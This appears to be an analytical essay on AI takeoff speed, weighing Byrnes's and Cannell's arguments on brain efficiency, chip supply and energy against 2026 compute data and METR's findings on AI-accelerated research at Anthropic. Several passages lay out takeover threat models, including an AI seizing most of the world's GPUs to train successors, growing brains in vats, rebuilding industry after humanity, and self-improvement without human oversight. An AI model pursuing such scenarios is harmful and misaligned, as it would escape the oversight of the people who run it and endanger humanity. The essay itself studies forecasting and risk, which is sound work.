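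Byrnes expects most of the work on the new kind of AI to come before it does anything impressive. After that, he thinks it would take very little work, perhaps 30 person-years at most, to make it far better than people at nearly everything. He compares it to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled player but needed few changes to go far beyond it. By contrast, he expects language models to run out of new things to learn near the human level, because they get most of their ability from imitating human writing. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, and he doubts that a language model could.

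Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human players, partly because early versions of any technology are poor. He estimated that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from the level of a skilled player to well beyond the best human. Each tenfold increase in computing moved it up by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how far a player stands from the average. He expects general AI to gain more slowly when it reaches the level of the best people, by about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computing. He also saw no reason why developers couldn't mix imitation into a new kind of AI to get useful results earlier.

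A second objection is that evolution keeps only changes that help, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that each helped when they were added. This suggests that engineers who rebuilt it would also see gradual gains. But engineers needn't rebuild it in the order in which it evolved. One analogy is copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Inventors improved the engine gradually, but a copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

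Byrnes also had to explain why so many well-funded researchers haven't found the core already. He compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had by then resisted proof for more than 160 years despite a $1 million prize. He argued that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find, so the core could be simple and still take people a long time to discover. He doubts that language models will find it on their own, and expects them to remain a research aid comparable to a search engine.

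In July 2026 he added a note saying he now finds it somewhat misleading to claim that language models have improved through a long series of small algorithmic gains totaling many orders of magnitude. To the extent that they have improved this way, he attributes it to their dependence on data and computing, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. If he is right, the measured rates are a poor guide to how fast a new kind of AI would improve, and they can't be used as evidence against a sudden jump.

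## How much a hardware limit would slow takeoff

If Byrnes is right, human-level AI needs so little computing that a shortage of chips could not hold it back. Cannell doesn't expect anyone to discover how to build AI with so little computing, and without that discovery chips matter a great deal. In 2023 he calculated how fast an AI could improve itself if nobody could build hardware much better than a brain.

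### The world's GPUs

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell assumes that an AI improves itself by designing a better network or learning rule and then training a successor with it. Each round of improvement therefore takes at least as long as a training run. New chips take months or years to arrive, and he doesn't expect nanotechnology to help, so the AI must use existing chips.

He estimated their number from Nvidia's accounts. The company took in about $27 billion a year and charged about $27,000 for a top GPU. It also sold many other products, so he put its output of top GPUs at a few hundred thousand a year. They lose their value in a few years, which meant that the world had fewer than a million. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, a million GPUs perform

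10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁶ FLOPs a day.

The brain comes in through the size of the training run. Cannell takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOPs for human-level AI, his estimate for a human lifetime of learning, and assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times as much. At the high end, an AI that controlled every GPU would need a little over a day to train one human-level successor and 12 days to train the next level up. At the low end, it could climb two levels in about 31 hours and a third in just under two weeks. (Cannell says perhaps three levels in a week, which is slightly too fast on his own figures.)

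If the same training took a millionth of the operations, a single GPU could finish it in 17 minutes to 28 hours, and the bound would be useless. So Cannell's argument depends on the brain's learning algorithm being efficient. The calculation doesn't include the heat a synapse gives off.

He considers a foom unlikely because it would need four things at once:

1. The first near-human AI has enough money or hacking skill to get most of the world's GPUs for at least a day. He guessed that only about 10% were available to rent, and that renting all of them would cost over $20 million a day.
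2. Its design is far ahead of what other teams have.
3. Training spread across the whole planet works about as well as training in one place.
4. Human-level training takes 10²⁴ FLOPs or less.

He thinks that without the third, a training run could use only a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would then take between 12 days and four months.

### The same calculation in 2026

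Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, about twice what Cannell assumed for a GPU. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch analysis, gives 20.2 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and allows three months for buyers to install them. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total at the end of 2022 would have been about 560,000 H100 equivalents. Cannell's million GPUs equal about 500,000, so his estimate was close.

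The stock at the end of 2026 is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.5 million of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents were new that year. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, the total would reach about 54 million in December. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest sites hold 12 million H100 equivalents, 27% of the world's total. That implies a total of 44 million in July, but the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

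| | Cannell, April 2023 | Installed by March 2026 | Extrapolated to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1 million GPUs | 20.2 million H100 equivalents | 54 million H100 equivalents |
| FLOPs per day | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs | 28 hours | 42 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Time for 10²⁷ | 12 days | 7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Time for 10²⁸ | 4 months | 3 days | 26 hours |

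The stock that Cannell called "all the world's compute" grew 40-fold in three years. Even with his high estimate for human-level training, an AI that controlled all of it could now get two levels above human in about three days. In 2023, such an AI couldn't have got one level above human in a week. These times assume 8-bit arithmetic. A 16-bit run would take about twice as long, because an H100 does about half as many operations at that precision. Real runs would also take longer because none use every chip at full speed.

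Training runs have grown almost as fast as the stock, so the bound has changed little when measured in the largest training runs. In 2023 the world's GPUs could have trained GPT-4 about four times a day. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the stock of March 2026 could do that about seven times a day.

Which comparison to use depends on whether human-level AI needs the largest training runs. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, often considerably less, including the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Vladimir Nesov replied that this covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Nesov guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for one of those and perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the next. Most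 of that year's Claude models therefore fall inside the range that Cannell gave in 2023 for human-level AI. These models are very capable, which counts in favour of his estimate and makes the 40-fold figure the better measure of how far his bound has loosened.

### What one company can do

No AI is likely to get hold of every chip on Earth. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Cannell's first condition matters less than it did, because an AI inside a large laboratory would start with many chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share at around 10 to 15% of the world's total. Out of 20 million H100 equivalents, that is 2 to 3 million, or four to six times as much computing as Cannell allowed for the whole planet.

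Spending on computing has changed as much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost $110 million a day, over five times what Cannell thought it would cost per day to rent every flagship GPU in existence.

The third condition still limits developers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month. Twenty runs total about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, so that site would need about a week for a run of 10²⁶ and two and a half months for one of 10²⁷. Lee expects a site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut those times to 16 hours and a week. A company that trains at one site therefore still faces a cycle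 of days to weeks, roughly what Cannell described, though by late 2027 each cycle should produce a much larger model.

### Whether each round needs a new training run

Some readers rejected the assumption that an AI has to retrain from scratch. One commenter expected large training runs to be rare. In this scenario, a company builds an artificial researcher as good as its own staff, copies it many times, and lets the copies improve the system by adjusting and combining existing models, which takes far less time than retraining from scratch. Cannell agreed with much of this but thought large runs would still matter, because GPUs are much better at training on existing text than at running a model through new experience of its own, so a model gains lasting knowledge mainly in training. The commenter replied that adjusting a trained model on new data is itself a short training run with lasting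 effects.

Later evidence supports the commenter on one point. Cannell assumed a tenfold increase in computing per level and noted that each GPT model had taken about 100 times as much as the last. GPT-5, released in 2025, broke that pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that following the pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOPs of initial training. OpenAI made a better model without that increase, so a developer can move up a level with much less than ten times the computing. The number of chips in the world is therefore a weaker guide to how long the next level would take.

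Two other commenters on Cannell's essay expected something between his view and Yudkowsky's. They imagined people and AIs working together on each new generation. The first few generations would take some months each and improve performance less than twofold. They guessed that the total gain would be around 100-fold in 6 to 12 months, which Cannell's bound does not rule out. Both thought a much faster jump was possible but unlikely.

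### A brain the size of a factory

In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Oliver Habryka proposed a factory-sized brain, which would need more power than a human brain but no better hardware. He pointed out that human brains use only a small part of the energy people produce. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 0.16 terawatts, equal to about 3% of the almost 5 terawatts that the world generates by Cannell's figure.

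Habryka also claimed that "easily 10–30" orders of magnitude of improvement are available without making anything denser. The lower figure is reasonable, since ten billion brains at 10 watts each would use 100 gigawatts, but the upper one would take the output of about 26,000 suns. A single large power station is still enough for his argument, because it could run a hundred million brains and no takeover scenario needs more.

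Another commenter there asked why energy, size and operations per second should be the measures that matter. Other possible measures include how many brain-sized intelligences a factory makes in a year and how fast a system takes in information from sensors around the world. People are nowhere near a physical limit on many such measures, and Cannell's physical arguments don't apply to these measures.

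### Cheap power and vats of brain tissue

During the 2023 prize contest, Byrnes argued that the debate about energy hardly mattered, because even if an AI server used 1,000 times as much power as a brain for the same performance, its electricity would cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. If a brain uses 20 watts, the server would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. He also expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to power them, because solar cells are so much easier to make than chips.

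He then described a scenario without chips, in which an AI that had mastered synthetic biology could grow brain tissue in vats tended by robots. Each brain could be much larger than a person could carry, cooled by liquid at 1 °C instead of warm blood, and linked by radio to a robot body elsewhere. Warehouses could hold millions of them. Even if all of Cannell's claims about efficiency are true, this scenario still ends with machines that outnumber and outthink people.

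Cannell objected that such brains would take too long to train, since silicon's advantage is faster thinking. Byrnes had a slower scenario in mind. People often tell him that an AI would never wipe out humanity, because its existing chips would eventually fail and it needs people to run chip factories. He answers that an AI with a few robots and a solar panel could rebuild industry over decades, using vats of brains if it couldn't make chips. His reply answers that objection but doesn't support the case for a fast takeoff, and Byrnes didn't claim that it did.

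Cannell had calculated that Nvidia's 2021 output could do as many operations per second as 5 million brains, or about 5,000 if memory is the limit. Byrnes also thought 5,000 would be plenty for a takeover, since Hitler and Stalin each took over a good part of humanity with one brain. Those two had millions of people to carry out their orders, so the comparison holds only if an AI could recruit followers too.

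### Birds and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo told Cannell in 2022 that $2,000 a year was nothing for a human-level AI. He had already criticized, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the argument that advanced AI must be far off because the brain has some impressive property that nobody knows how to give to a machine. He argued that the same reasoning would have failed for flight.

Kokotajlo imagines two people arguing in the late 1800s. One says that flying machines will come soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The other lists everything nobody understands about birds, such as how they soar without flapping or steer without crashing. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures for historical engines, and the first speaker turned out to be right, since engines reached the ratio of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew. He thinks the brothers' insights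 explain why they were the ones who invented the aeroplane, but that progress in engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

He gives two reasons to expect something similar with AI. First, having more of the main ingredient makes the design problem easier, so a builder with powerful engines, or a lot of computing, can succeed with a crude design. Second, evolution produces intricate and efficient designs whether or not a crude one would work. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, would not fit through the birth canal, and would slow the animal down, so evolution had to find clever ways to get the same ability from a smaller one. Our brains would therefore look the same even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for human-level AI.

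The brain's efficiency is therefore almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence for his positive claim because it is only one case. He wants someone to check whether other inventions with a biological counterpart followed the same course. He accepts that an argument from a property of the brain can be good if it shows that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find it soon.

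Cannell said he mostly agreed with the essay and saw his own work, which also points to short timelines, as support for it. Kokotajlo later conceded that his comparison didn't contradict Cannell. The comparison is about when AI arrives and leaves open what happens afterwards. But Vaniver's point about cheap fuel suggests an answer, since aeroplanes kept getting faster for decades without matching a bird's efficiency.

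### Scarce chips and hungry robots

Cannell accepted most of what Byrnes said about electricity. He calculated that the world's entire electricity output, under 5 terawatts, would run 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each, and said that chip production was by far the tighter limit. He also told Habryka that GPT-4 had already used a noticeable fraction of Nvidia's output of top GPUs, and that even a tenfold increase in production would take time.

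The stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, so it took about two years to grow tenfold. Chips are still scarce because demand has grown faster. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the text AI models generate is growing much faster than the capacity to generate it. Manufacturers and developers are also getting more from each chip. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as raw computing, which rose 2.6-fold. Cannell was therefore right that chips would be the bottleneck, but supply has grown quickly enough that this bottleneck would delay an AI's expansion by months or years, not decades.

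A ceiling of 250 million AIs would not reassure many people either. The world has about nine million researchers, so this ceiling would allow nearly 30 AIs for each of them, all working around the clock. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* thought the ceiling would be higher, with limited power stopping a foom at about the scale of human civilisation until the AI could build more power stations.

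Robots are Cannell's best example of a machine that has to be efficient. A humanoid robot carries a battery of around two kilowatt-hours, which a 20-kilowatt computer would drain in six minutes. He thinks this is part of why robotics lags behind other AI, and that it will continue to lag until hardware becomes more like the brain. But as with Byrnes's vats, a robot with a radio link can leave its computer in a building with mains power. Efficiency then matters only where the link is too slow or unreliable, such as when the robot is catching itself in a fall or working deep underground. This would limit a takeover that needed millions of robots, but not a takeoff in software and research.

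### How much room chips have left

Cannell expected human-level AI to become feasible only near the end of conventional chip progress. Nvidia rates its later main AI chips well above the one that was standard when he wrote.

| Chip | Launched | Power | Eight-bit operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 watts | 0.62 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 watts | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² |
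| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 watts | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹² |

The energy efficiency of chips rose almost threefold over three generations, or about 30% a year. Installed computing power has grown more than threefold every year, so most of the increase has come from making more chips and giving them more power, which is Habryka's route.

A brain with 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second on 10 watts performs 10¹³ events per joule, about twice the B200's number of operations per joule. By Cannell's count, a GPU needs about 100 operations to do the work of one synaptic event, so the brain is about 200 times more efficient.

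Estimates of how much more efficient chips can become differ widely. Cannell thought in 2022 that a GPU at the end of Moore's law would be only about three times as efficient as one from 2021, and the B200 has already reached that level. Some of the gain came from better circuits, so it doesn't refute his estimate for transistors. The newest chips also gain more from lower precision. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after the B200's, is 4.4 times faster at 8 bits than at 16, while older chips were only twice as fast. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the minimum energy that switching, wires and leakage use in any conventional chip, and their central estimate left room for a 200-fold improvement in efficiency.

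If the 200-fold figure is right, energy per operation can still improve more than 100-fold, which would take chipmakers about two decades at the recent pace. That would be about two more levels on Cannell's scale, far less than the millionfold gap he read into Yudkowsky's claim. If Cannell is right, this improvement is almost over, and developers can only keep buying more chips.

How close AI is to human efficiency depends on the task. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. Few people could write most of those answers in that time. An agent that generated a thousand times as much text would use about as much energy as a brain does in 12 hours, and many such jobs would take a person longer than that. Agents that run on cheap models may use less still. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,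 reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion of them could soon exist. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* implies that each H100 equivalent draws about 670 watts. At that rate, if that many agents ran on 20 to 54 million H100 equivalents, each agent would draw 7 to 18 watts.

These comparisons are rough, and a model that uses little energy is not equivalent to a person, but they suggest that Cannell's forecast was too pessimistic about energy. He expected the first human-level agents to draw about a kilowatt each. Models now do some human work using about as much energy as a brain, and chips may still have much room to improve.

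### What recent arguments about takeoff depend on

The brain's energy efficiency has almost disappeared from the debate about takeoff. Forethought, a research nonprofit, argued in 2025 that takeoff depends on how much software improves each time research effort doubles. If software efficiency more than doubles, AI systems that do research could speed up their own progress without new chips. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, built its *AI 2027* scenario around a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research at each stage of its ability. Neither argument depends on how much heat a synapse gives off. Epoch AI counts chips, money and training runs in its reports.

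The case for gradual progress doesn't depend on a hardware limit either. Erdil and Besiroglu later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, with Matthew Barnett. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Yudkowsky's claim that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They argue that a long continuum separates powerless AIs from AIs that could take over the world. They place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut the company down and it couldn't easily conquer anyone. They argue that AIs would pass through the same middle range, where developers could find and fix problems, as they have from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

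Two of the three had published a physical limit on chips, but they left it out. They rely instead on the observation that most technologies develop in steps, which is a reasonable default but doesn't establish how long the steps last. Developers would have far fewer chances to learn from mistakes if AIs crossed the middle range in a few months rather than 20 years, so their argument needs some estimate of speed.

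### AI research that speeds itself up

The best recent measurements of the speed of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

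The estimate is very uncertain. It runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the conclusion follows. Kwa, who works at METR, raises a problem with a related measure, the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. AI lets a team test more ideas, but the team may find good ones no more often than before. If half of a researcher's work is something other than coding and AI can't speed it up, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's output.

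Doubling the pace is much less than the foom that Cannell argued against. Epoch AI measured an eight-month halving time for algorithms, which is a gain of almost threefold a year. Twice that pace would give eightfold a year. The two commenters who expected a slower kind of foom in 2023 imagined a gain of about a hundredfold in a year or less.

The debate is now about whether the acceleration of AI research will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, whose 2020 forecast set off the original dispute, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the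 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI as increasingly building the next version of itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the industry must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, and discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to set common limits using measurements of the models. Outsiders could check a limit on computing more easily, but it is weaker because most Claude models came from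 small training runs. Nesov guesses that one generation of Claude models took about 25,000 H100s' worth of computing, roughly 1/800 of the world's stock.

Scarce computing could still interrupt the process, because researchers need chips for experiments as well as for training, and an AI that thinks of ideas faster doesn't make the experiments run faster. METR looked for this problem and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. That conclusion covers about the next year, which is too short to test a limit that Cannell expected to constrain progress over decades.
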